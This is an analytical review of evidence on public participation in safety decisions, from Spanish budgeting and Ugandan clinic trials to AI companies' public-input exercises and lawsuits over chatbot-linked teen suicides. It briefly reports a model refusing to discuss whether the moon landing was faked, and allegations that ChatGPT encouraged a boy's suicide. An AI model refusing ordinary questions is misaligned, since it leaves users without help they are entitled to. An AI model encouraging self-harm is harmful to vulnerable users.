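In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend a set part of the public budget. Font and colleagues suggest that it does well because the council has already given up control of the money and residents often help to oversee the spending afterwards. The town's size, its wealth and the number of participatory exercises it had held before made no detectable difference to whether the council did what people asked.

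The figures probably make the councils look better than they were. The worst-run exercises left no records, and the study left out those that produced no proposals. Council staff also supplied much of the information. The finding about internal support needs some care too, because the researchers interviewed people years after the events. A politician may remember always supporting a cycle path that is now popular, which would make support look like a better predictor than it was.

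Most of the proposals were modest, such as a walking trail from a castle or a centre for new businesses. We can learn little about safety from them, and officials would presumably have been less willing to accept a proposal to close a chemical plant. The proposals are useful because they show how officials choose when they can take what they like from a list.

### How adoption rates mislead

Organisers of public exercises often report the share of recommendations that an authority adopted. That share is easy to calculate, but on its own it is very weak evidence of influence. Font and colleagues think many of the successful Spanish proposals would probably have gone ahead even if no resident had asked for them.

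The adoption rate depends heavily on what residents propose. Suppose two town councils adopt proposals at the same rates as the Spanish councils, fully adopting 42% of those that fit existing practice and 26% of those that challenge it. If residents of the first town make 80 proposals that fit and 20 that challenge, their council fully adopts about 39. If the numbers are reversed in the second town, its council fully adopts about 29. The second council looks less responsive only because its residents made more proposals that challenge existing practice.

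Adoption rates also mislead when the authority was going to act anyway. If a panel of neighbours makes twenty recommendations to a chemical company and the company adopts fifteen, it can announce a rate of 75%. But if twelve of the fifteen were already in next year's plan, the panel changed at most three things. Two of those might be new signs and a newsletter, while the company turned down the one request that would have cost it money, to store less of its most toxic gas on the site. Another panel might have only one of its four recommendations adopted, a rate of 25%, but if that one reduced the store of gas, it did far more for the neighbours' safety.

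After the British debate on genetically modified crops, ministers promised a code of practice. They might have promised it without the debate, since their own advisers had separately recommended one, but the debate may have made the promise harder to drop.

Adoption rates can also overstate a panel's influence because its members censor themselves. If a facilitator tells them to be realistic, or the organisers have ruled out the difficult questions in advance, they leave out the recommendations that officials would have refused. An authority could then adopt every recommendation without giving anything up.

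A recommendation that is easy to carry out is not always trivial. The Cambridge review board defended its rule on weakened bacteria partly because the rule gave researchers little trouble, and asking about old sewers takes almost no effort. A recommendation's importance depends on whether the authority would have acted without it and how much risk the action removes, and the effort required is only a rough guide to either.

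An evaluator could measure a panel's influence more accurately by recording the authority's plans and budget before the panel meets, then counting only the departures from them. The most informative recommendations are those that officials initially opposed. In the Spanish study, councils fully adopted about 17% of the proposals that did not have strong support from both politicians and civil servants. Even that figure probably overstates how often officials gave way, since some of those proposals had strong support from one of the two groups. In a British survey that Font and colleagues cite, only a third of local authorities thought that public participation had significantly affected their final decisions.

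### What goes with influence in more than one study

Three of these studies link resources to influence. Spanish councils adopted more proposals from exercises with facilitators, consultants and good information. Unions seem to have reduced injuries mainly in large mines, and only after years of training. The FDA reviewed drugs faster for diseases with a wealthy patient organisation. Community members on ethics boards had no clear role and often felt unsure of themselves as reviewers, which fits the same pattern, with less support going with less influence. Money may partly be a sign of goodwill, though, since a council that pays for proper information has probably already decided to take the answers seriously.

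Participatory budgeting and the miners' contract also give lay people control over something specific. Residents allocate a sum of money, and miners can close a section of the mine. Both groups can check afterwards whether anyone has acted, because residents often help oversee the spending and miners return to the same tunnels on their next shift.

The other common feature is what happens to the people in charge if they say no. Spanish councils mostly accepted proposals that were cheap or that they already liked, so they gave up little by agreeing. According to Carpenter, the FDA hurries because delay brings public criticism. Mine operators face a committee that can halt production. We cannot tell from the studies which of these kinds of pressure works best, partly because the advantages tend to occur together. A large union mine has trained members, a binding contract and professional staff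 to call on, and Morantz had no group of mines with only one of the three.

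## Randomised experiments on lay involvement

Morantz could not separate the effects of the different advantages that large union mines had, but an experimenter can isolate one advantage by randomly choosing which groups receive it. Random assignment also balances managers' existing willingness to listen to patients, since a hospital whose managers already do so is equally likely to land in either group.

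Researchers have seldom run randomised experiments on lay involvement in decisions that people share. By 2014 they had run more than 200 trials of ways to involve patients in decisions about their own treatment, but Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014), in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, knew of none on decisions affecting a whole population. A shared decision covers everyone in a community, so researchers have to randomise entire communities, and they rarely have many to work with. Major safety decisions also tend to be made only once. Congress was not going to assign lay involvement at random among the states that stored nerve agent, and a company that lets patients help design a drug trial will not run a second version without them for comparison.

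### Health priorities in Quebec

Boivin and colleagues studied a real decision in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with 145,000 people. In 2010–2011 the region's health authority told six local health centres to set priorities for improving the prevention and care of chronic diseases such as diabetes. Each centre chose from a list of 37 quality measures, and its choices went into its financial contract with the authority.

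First, 83 patients from the six communities spent a day learning about local services, and each voted for five of the measures. The researchers then chose three communities at random to involve patients further. The professionals there saw how the patients had voted, and 17 of the patients joined them for two days to agree on a list. In the other three communities, the professionals deliberated for two days without patients and did not see the votes. In all, 89 professionals took part.

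The researchers measured agreement between patients' and professionals' rankings on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The score rose from 0.27 to 0.69 in the communities that involved patients, and from 0.18 to 0.19 in the others. The paper reports the difference between these changes as a 41% increase in agreement, but it is 0.41 points on the scale, which is a bigger change than a 41% increase would be.

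Some of this convergence was bound to happen, because people who spend two days trying to agree usually move closer together. The professionals' choices are better evidence that patients had influence. Patients ranked a timely appointment with a family doctor or nurse second among their priorities. Professionals who deliberated with patients moved towards that view, while none of those who deliberated without patients made it a priority. Patients also came to give less weight to respect and empathy, which few professionals had supported.

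Involving patients added 17% to the cost, an average of $9,427 per community, and the groups took 10% longer to reach agreement. The money paid for recruitment, an expert facilitator and $100 a day for each patient. Many committees give one or two patients a seat with no preparation, as American ethics boards often do with their community members. This trial does not show that such patients would have the same influence.

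Six communities is also a very small sample, with only 20 ways to divide it into two groups of three. Even if all three communities with patients had outscored all three without, random assignment alone would produce that result one time in 20. Boivin and colleagues put the probability of a chance result below 1 in 100, but a figure that low has to rely on statistical assumptions as well as the random assignment.

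The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that lay involvement changed the decision, which is the first of the four questions about effect. It stopped before anyone could see whether patients got appointments sooner. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a later review, called it the most rigorous study it found, but noted that the experiment could not assess whether local officials would carry out the priorities.

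### Recruiting patients for drug trials

The National Academies predicted in 1993 that AIDS trials designed with activists would recruit faster, but gave no figures. Slow recruitment is still common. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* that only 56% of the trials funded by one large British programme enrol as many patients as first planned. They combined the results of seven randomised studies in which patients or other lay people had helped with recruitment, and found that involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16%.

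The odds of joining are the number of patients who join divided by the number who do not. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 patients and 100 join, which was roughly the average rate in these studies. The odds are 100 to 900, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.16 gives 0.129, which means about 114 patients join and enrolment rises from 10% to 11.4%. The range of statistical uncertainty is one to 30 extra patients per 1,000 invited.

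Even this small gain may not all be due to lay people. Nearly all the randomised studies tested better information for patients, and most combined lay advice with something else, such as a professional designer or a new video. In the only study that tested lay involvement by itself, veterans of the 1991 Gulf War edited the information sheet for a trial of treatments for their illnesses, with no clear effect on enrolment.

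Crocker and colleagues found no study that measured the effect of patients helping to choose a trial's question or design. The AIDS activists had their main influence on those choices, for example when advocates' objections contributed to the redesign of the trial of AZT in pregnancy. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about the kind of involvement that made the activists famous.

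Adding twelve non-randomised studies raised the estimate to 1.87, which would take enrolment from 10% to about 17%. The reviewers judged all twelve to be at serious or critical risk of bias. These studies also tested more ambitious methods, so the larger estimate could reflect better interventions, bias or both. Their results varied widely. When Catholic church partners designed and delivered a recruitment campaign among Mexican Americans, the odds of enrolling were 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. When churches recruited African Americans with diabetes, the odds were less than half as high as when the health system recruited them, perhaps because people did not want fellow worshippers to know about their illness.

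The same mixture of studies produced the review's most quoted finding, that involvement works better when the people involved have lived with the disease. The odds ratio was 3.14 when such people were involved and 1.07 when they were not. Lived experience is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

Evidence on keeping patients in a trial was inconclusive overall, but one randomised study had a clear result. Researchers gave some of the 632 women in a cervical screening trial a community health adviser, a lay person who helped them with personal obstacles to attending. The odds of completing all follow-up visits were 2.5 times as high for women with an adviser. Trials that lose fewer people estimate a drug's risks more reliably, so such help could improve safety indirectly, but none of these studies tested whether it did.

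### Community monitoring of Ugandan clinics

Experiments in Uganda came much closer to measuring safety because the researchers counted child deaths. In 2004 about half the staff of a typical rural clinic were absent on any given day, and patients waited more than two hours. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) tested whether residents could improve the service. They randomly assigned half of 50 public clinics in nine districts to a programme of report cards and meetings.

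Each report card compared a clinic with other clinics and the national standard on matters such as the supply of drugs. Facilitators discussed it with residents and staff separately, then brought them together to agree on what each side would do. They returned six months later to review progress. After a year, absenteeism and waiting times had fallen, and the clinics were seeing about 20% more outpatients than those without the programme. Deaths of children under five were 33% lower in one published account of the results and 26% lower in another.

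Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the original results. They found strong support for the changes in staff behaviour and clinic use, but weaker support for the effects on health. Vaccination rates were already higher in the programme's communities before it began. One of the local organisations that ran the meetings had also been active in some areas beforehand. Adjusting for this made the estimated effects on child deaths and children's weight smaller and less certain.

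The original team returned after more than four years and found that deaths of children under five were still 23% lower, although the facilitators had done little in the meantime (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*). This makes it less likely that the first-year result was due to chance. Lasting differences between the two groups of communities, such as the earlier presence of a local organisation, could still explain the lower mortality, because the researchers were comparing the same places.

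They also ran a second trial with 25 other clinics, in which residents and staff held similar meetings without report cards. After two years, the meetings had made little difference to care or health. The action plans suggest this was because residents and staff without performance figures mostly asked for outside help, such as more government money, while those with figures concentrated on things they could change themselves, such as absent staff and opening hours. The trial was small, though, and had a good chance of detecting a fall in child deaths only if it was about 40% or more, so it could easily have missed a fall as large as the one in the first trial.

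A decade after the first trial, a group of civil society organisations tried to copy the original programme as closely as possible on a larger scale. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) compared 187 clinics in sixteen districts that had either the full programme or none, and followed 7,288 households for 20 months after the programme began.

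| | Trial begun in 2004 | Trial begun in 2007 | Trial begun in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 50 | 25 | 187 |
| Report cards on performance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quality of care | Improved | Little change | Improved slightly |
| Use of clinics | Rose | Little change | No change |
| Child deaths | Fell by about a quarter to a third in the first year | No clear change | No change |

In the largest trial, the quality of care rose by 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. Most usefully, clinics ran out of essential drugs less often, by about six percentage points. Staff may have ordered drugs more promptly or stolen fewer to sell privately. Residents did not monitor or press the staff any more than before, and there was no sign that the programme saved children's lives. Because the trial was large, Raffler and colleagues could rule out all but very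 small effects on most of these outcomes.

### Information without power over staff

Residents had no formal power over staff in any of these trials. A local committee could monitor a clinic but not discipline anyone, and only district officials could suspend or dismiss a worker. Lack of power alone therefore cannot explain why child deaths fell in one trial and not in another.

Raffler and colleagues think a more important difference was how bad conditions were at the start. About 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five when the first trial began, compared with 59 when theirs did. Persuading parents to visit the clinic can save lives if many sick children never see a nurse, but there is less to gain once most already go. In Raffler and colleagues' trial, child deaths fell in the areas where the baseline survey had recorded any. A similar programme also reduced child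 deaths in Sierra Leone, where the starting rate was 145 per 1,000. Programmes in Tanzania and Indonesia, where far fewer children died, had no detectable effect on care. The explanation fits these results, but it relies on subgroups and on comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira's reanalysis suggests that the first trial may also have overstated the benefit.

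Residents' lack of power may still explain why they did not press harder. Someone who learns that the local clinic is worse than average cannot tell whether the nurse is lazy or the government has failed to send supplies, and the nurse has an incentive to blame the government. Residents who confronted the nurse could lose time and goodwill, and they had no penalty to threaten if nothing changed. Fewer than one in five households in the programme's villages had heard of the meetings.

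The programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who can discipline staff, attended the meetings. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have gone to places that were likely to improve anyway. But residents were no more active where officials attended, which suggests that the staff were responding to their superiors.

Giving lay people information may still be useful. In the first trial, residents with report cards seem to have achieved a great deal, and even in the largest trial the staff improved a little after seeing how they compared with others. But an organisation that publishes its safety record and gives neighbours no way to make it act is relying on its own staff to respond. The Ugandan trials suggest that this response can be small and may not improve the outcome that matters. No trial tested this directly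 by giving some communities the power to discipline staff and others only information.

### Ranking risks from the same evidence

Safety authorities also have to decide which of many risks to deal with first. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method for ranking risks with groups of lay people or officials. Experts define the risks, choose attributes for comparing them, such as the expected number of deaths, and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Participants rank the risks alone, then in a small group. To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

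Using an invented school let the researchers control what participants knew. In a real town, two people might rank a chemical plant differently because one had read about a leak. In the experiment, everyone worked from the same facts, so differences were more likely to come from how they weighed those facts. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) had participants rank the risks by judging each one as a whole, and also judge how much each attribute mattered, so that a second ranking could be derived from those weights. The two rankings matched reasonably well, and different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes were most important.

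This result shows that the method gives stable answers, but not that lay people would give the same ones, because the 218 participants were professional risk managers. The researchers planned to measure agreement between groups of lay participants, according to the *Grantee Research Project Results* of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which funded the work. More direct evidence comes from *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), a doctoral study at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Members of the public used the method to rank threats to the United States, and the study found their answers consistent enough to recommend the method for that purpose.

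Consistent rankings can still be wrong, because if a summary sheet underestimates a danger, everyone who relies on it may make the same mistake. These experiments also cannot show how close informed lay people come to experts. Lay people agree with experts on the facts partly because experts write the sheets, and the weights are value judgements, so there is no expert answer to compare them with. The experiments do suggest that non-specialists could work through a long list of dangers in an orderly way if someone prepared good material. Preparing it is expensive and gives a lot of influence to whoever does it.

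In a Vermont project, residents who answered an informal survey worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. An advisory committee of citizens who spent a year studying the state's environmental problems ranked indoor air and radon among the highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle. The committee's members were not randomly assigned, so they may have thought differently from the start. Their better-informed ranking did not, on its own, change how the state spent its money, and the budget stayed closer to the survey's priorities.

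### Why rare disasters are harder to study

The Ugandan researchers could measure deaths because so many children were dying. They planned the long-term study around about 15,000 child-years of observation, where a child-year is one child followed for one year. At the 2005 death rate, they could expect roughly 500 deaths, enough for a good chance of detecting a fall of a quarter. Serious accidents at chemical plants are far too rare for a similar trial to detect such a change.

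Residents near a clinic can also see much of what they are judging. They know whether the nurse came to work and whether there was any medicine, and if a change helps, they find out within weeks. People living near a plant may be unable to tell that a safety valve is faulty until it has to work. They would need inspection records and someone to interpret them, so their position is closer to the Alaskan council's than to a Ugandan villager's.

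Experiments have also tested mostly weak forms of participation. Patients in Quebec helped to write a list, lay people in the recruitment studies mostly improved leaflets, and Ugandan residents could complain. None of these researchers gave a randomly chosen group a veto or a right to stop work like the one the American miners have. So the results are poor evidence for or against binding powers, whether the effects were small, as in some of these trials, or large, as in the first Ugandan trial.

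Researchers could learn more by measuring something that happens more often than disasters. They might give many review panels the same safety plan, containing several deliberate flaws, then add trained lay members to a random half of the panels and count how many flaws each panel found. That would be cheap, and it would show whether lay members notice things that experts miss. But the number of flaws found would be a surrogate endpoint, like a CD4 count in an HIV trial, because a panel might become very good at finding planted flaws and still overlook the one that causes an accident.

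## Public input exercises run by AI companies and governments

An AI developer can build the same product with and without public input and compare the two, which most safety authorities cannot do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. OpenAI, Meta and the government of Taiwan have also asked lay people how AI should behave, but without making such a comparison.

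### How votes became a trained model

A language model such as Claude learns from a vast amount of text before its developer trains it to behave in particular ways. Anthropic does this with a method called constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, or constitution. An AI model compares two possible answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle. Further training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Anthropic's staff compiled Claude's constitution from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) then drew up another with the public, as they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

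The participants were 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily by race, which the survey company did not track. The organizers left out people who had never read about generative AI or talked about it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That is a fair reason to leave the statement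 out of a constitution, but the researchers did not ask participants whether a model should have that ability, which is also a safety decision.

The researchers used Polis to sort participants by their votes into two groups, one about half the size of the other. To keep the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, they scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, the score is only 0.57, although about 83% of all participants agree. The researchers kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72, so at least 72% of each group had to agree with a statement. They chose that cut-off because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and they thought training was more likely to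 work with a list of similar length.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but cautions that it is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring was stricter than a simple majority, but it protected a minority only if its members voted alike on enough subjects to form one of the two groups. People who use wheelchairs, for example, would probably have been spread across both groups.

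Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### How the two models differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on behaviour to avoid.

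The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the standard model, by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. The direction of this gap is a little uncertain, because the paper's table labels the scale "harmfulness" while its text calls it harmlessness.

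The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer. When asked "Should we legalize murder?", the public model tended to advise against it, while the standard model tended to refuse to discuss it.

The constitution is the most likely cause of these differences, since nothing else differed between the models. But the researchers trained only one pair of models, and they tested the effect of a different constitution, not of involving the public. If an Anthropic employee had thought of adding a principle about disability, the result would presumably have been similar. The bias score is also an indirect measure, because it comes from set questions rather than from how the model treats real users. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to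 measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

The participants largely determined the text of the public constitution, but Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude, its commercial model, and took one idea from the public's. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, credits this exercise for a new principle on respect for disability rights. Anthropic does not appear to have held another such vote. When it published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said it had received feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

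### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It had earlier paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public views, and OpenAI reported that many of the teams found that public opinion changed from day to day.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Spec. OpenAI chose requests on which reasonable people might disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

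To find out where participants disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate participants' agreement with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have leaned towards popular answers whatever the Spec required.

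OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed changes, and tested whether they brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, then used an AI model to check them against the participants' reasons. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. However, a researcher could not read the answers of a million people. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals from either method matched what they had meant.

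### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and rejected

The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives one example of an adopted change. It clarified the rule on political persuasion but barely changed it. The Spec already allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, and makes clear that this applies whichever politician, party or campaign the content is about.

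Many participants also favoured letting the model tailor political content more closely to its audience. OpenAI rejected this because someone could use it to target individual voters on a large scale. Its rules for political campaigns ban individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first.

A large share of survey participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had intended to allow it before the survey, so the survey deserves little credit for the plan. The company deferred the change until it had worked out safeguards. In October 2025 it said it would go ahead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*), and its chief executive defended the decision against critics.

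None of these three cases led OpenAI to give up a position it wanted to keep, which would have been the clearest sign of participants' influence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes since the first version in 2024, but that feedback includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised surveys.

In January 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which turned the criteria that participants had rated or written for a good answer into checklists for 986 requests. Participants often wanted incompatible things. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version of each checklist, with at most four highly rated criteria that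 did not conflict, but they acknowledge that these shorter versions often reflect the dominant view.

They then asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, to rank new answers to some of the requests. When two answers had different checklist scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The checklists therefore contain some information about what people want, but a model that followed them would still often give a user the answer they liked less. OpenAI released the checklists as a research tool and stressed that they represent the participants' views, not its own.

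OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. OpenAI linked the update to models getting smarter and taking more consequential actions. The update also retired some sections, which makes it harder to trace what happened to wording from the 2025 survey.

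### Meta's community forums

Meta let participants discuss the questions with each other, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done. Its forums used deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, and then answer the survey again. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people took part in the 2023 forum on AI chatbots. They came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that another forum, in October 2024, considered how AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, should personalise what they do.

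The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), Meta's partner in the 2023 forum, found some substantial changes of opinion after the discussions. Participants in every country rated the event at 8 out of 10 or higher. The ratings suggest that people found it worthwhile, but they don't show whether Meta acted on the results.

Meta has been vague about what it did with the findings from its Community Forums. It says that it uses them to "inform product and policy decisions", but this does not show whether they changed any decision. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that publishing the results would help other companies, researchers and governments. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but acknowledged that the company was still working out how best to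 use such input.

The most specific claim that the forums had influenced a company came from Max Chen of Meta, at a meeting with Taiwan's government in April 2024. He presented Meta's support for labelling AI-generated content as a response to what participants had wanted. But he also described the labels as part of an industry-wide effort, and Taiwan was asking for them at the same meeting, so Meta might well have adopted them without the forum. No product change can be confidently traced to the forums.

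### Taiwan's assembly on AI and information integrity

A government, unlike a company, can turn a recommendation into law, but Taiwan first used public input to train a model. In 2023 its Ministry of Digital Affairs worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a public exercise that combined Polis with workshops in Taipei and Tainan. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, said the exercise produced constitutional documents for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model that anyone can download. Tang did not describe a second model for comparison, as Huang and colleagues did.

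In 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an assembly on false information and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that officials texted 200,000 random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies, and then selected people to match the population by age, gender and place of residence. Because fewer than 1% of the numbers produced a valid reply, the participants may still have been unusually interested in the subject. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups, using software that managed speaking turns. The assembly was not entirely lay, because 12 of the groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields.

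Participants disagreed about how much to rely on companies to regulate themselves. Some wanted heavy fines, and there was a call to suspend any AI system found to compromise information integrity until it had been reviewed and improved. The ministry also reported support for evaluating AI products and for giving citizens an ongoing role in making the rules.

The next month Tang put the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The transcript, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, shows that Tang chose three requests with overwhelming support:

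- label AI-generated answers and cite their sources;
- suspend the accounts of users who persistently post deceptive content;
- mark AI-generated images and video so that viewers can recognise them.

The call to suspend AI systems themselves was not among the three. Google's representative replied by describing a tool that lets people who post on YouTube declare realistic AI-generated content. Google had announced the policy the year before and launched the tool in March, so the meeting could not have prompted either. Meta's Chen supported labels but pointed out AI-generated content is not necessarily harmful.

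The ministry also linked the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law. The draft barred online advertising platforms from running fraudulent advertisements and required them to disclose when an advertisement used a deepfake of a person. Taiwan's parliament passed the law in July 2024. None of the company exercises came as close to changing a law, but the cabinet had already proposed the draft when the ministry linked it to the assembly. According to Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, government and parliamentary priorities shifted fundamentally towards fighting fraud in 2022.

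Tang later described the assembly as a response to scam advertisements that used deepfakes, and said Taiwan could not simply impose censorship from above. The official topics were broader. The first, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. The assembly probably made new duties for platforms easier to defend in a country wary of censorship, but it is much less likely that the government would have done nothing about fraud without it.

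### Whether anyone asked about dangerous capabilities or release

| Exercise | What participants did | What followed | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Proposed and voted on principles | A research model, and one principle for Claude | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's survey | Ranked answers and gave reasons | Clearer wording in the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
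| Meta's forums | Discussed options and answered surveys | No clearly traceable product change | Meta |
| Taiwan's assembly | Discussed options and answered surveys | Requests to four companies, and support for a law already in draft | Ministers, parliament and the companies |

Most of the questions in these exercises were about tone, values and content. These can matter for safety, since the way a chatbot answers someone who hints at suicide may affect whether that person lives. But none of the exercises asked lay people whether a model was too dangerous to release, which test results should stop a release, or how securely a company should contain a model during testing.

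OpenAI's survey came closest to the rules on what a model must refuse. Its requests covered parts of the Spec's "Stay in bounds" section, which contains hard limits meant to prevent serious harm. One request was for help adopting a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. But OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority over the model. The rules with the most authority include those against contributing to catastrophe, so participants had the least chance of changing the rules that matter most for safety. The survey also wasn't about the Preparedness Framework, a separate document that mainly covers danger from a model's most advanced abilities.

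In Taiwan, the call to suspend harmful AI systems concerned whether a technology should keep operating, but it was not among Tang's three requests to the companies. Tang also invited them to submit models to a new government evaluation centre, if possible before release, and said that the assemblies would help define standards that no automatic test could settle. This would give lay people a part in writing a safety test. The example Tang showed was much more modest, checking whether a model used the Taiwanese word for "potato" rather than the one common in mainland China.

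Huang and colleagues also acknowledged that their work had not dealt with public input into a company's organisation or governance. They warned that their method could do harm by distracting people from such input.

### Why developers kept control

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally partly because a survey about single answers cannot show risks that arise at scale. A reader may correctly judge one political message written for one voter to be harmless, but the danger comes from a campaign sending ten million different messages, each designed to work on its recipient. Participants also considered erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI therefore wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes.

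These are good reasons not to treat the survey as a binding vote, but weaker reasons to keep lay people out of the final decision. OpenAI designed the survey around single answers. It could have explained the risks of mass targeting and given participants time to question experts, which the Cambridge board had before it ruled on gene-splicing. The company accepts that it needs methods with more context and time.

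Participants wanted fewer restrictions on tailored political content and erotica than OpenAI had in place. If their view had been binding, the model would have become more permissive before anyone had worked out the safeguards. Patients' campaigns for faster drug approval carried a similar risk, so giving the public more power over AI does not always lead to more caution.

Critics suspect that such exercises mainly produce good publicity. VentureBeat asked whether OpenAI's attempt to bring democracy into AI was more than PR. The suspicion is reasonable, because the company chooses the questions and participants, interprets the answers, decides what to do, and can present the result as the public's view. OpenAI says a key goal of the work is to make its decisions about model behaviour more legitimate, and it worries that people may not trust a process with so many automated steps.

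Huang and colleagues released the votes and code behind their constitution, so anyone can check how they chose the principles. OpenAI published its survey data and described popular proposals it had rejected. This openness makes it unlikely that the exercises were only for show, but it gave participants no power. OpenAI staff from several departments approve changes to the Spec. Participants who thought the staff had misjudged a proposal had no right to a second opinion, unlike worried relatives of patients in English hospitals, who now have that right.

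## Pressure on AI companies from families, users and local residents

OpenAI and Meta invited people to take part in their survey and forums, but others have put pressure on AI companies without being invited. Parents have sued over the deaths of their children, ChatGPT users have protested against the loss of a favourite model, and residents have fought plans for data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

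### Parents' lawsuits and what followed

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of them. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025.

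| Date | Pressure | Changes by companies and lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raines sue; 44 state attorneys general warn technology companies | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
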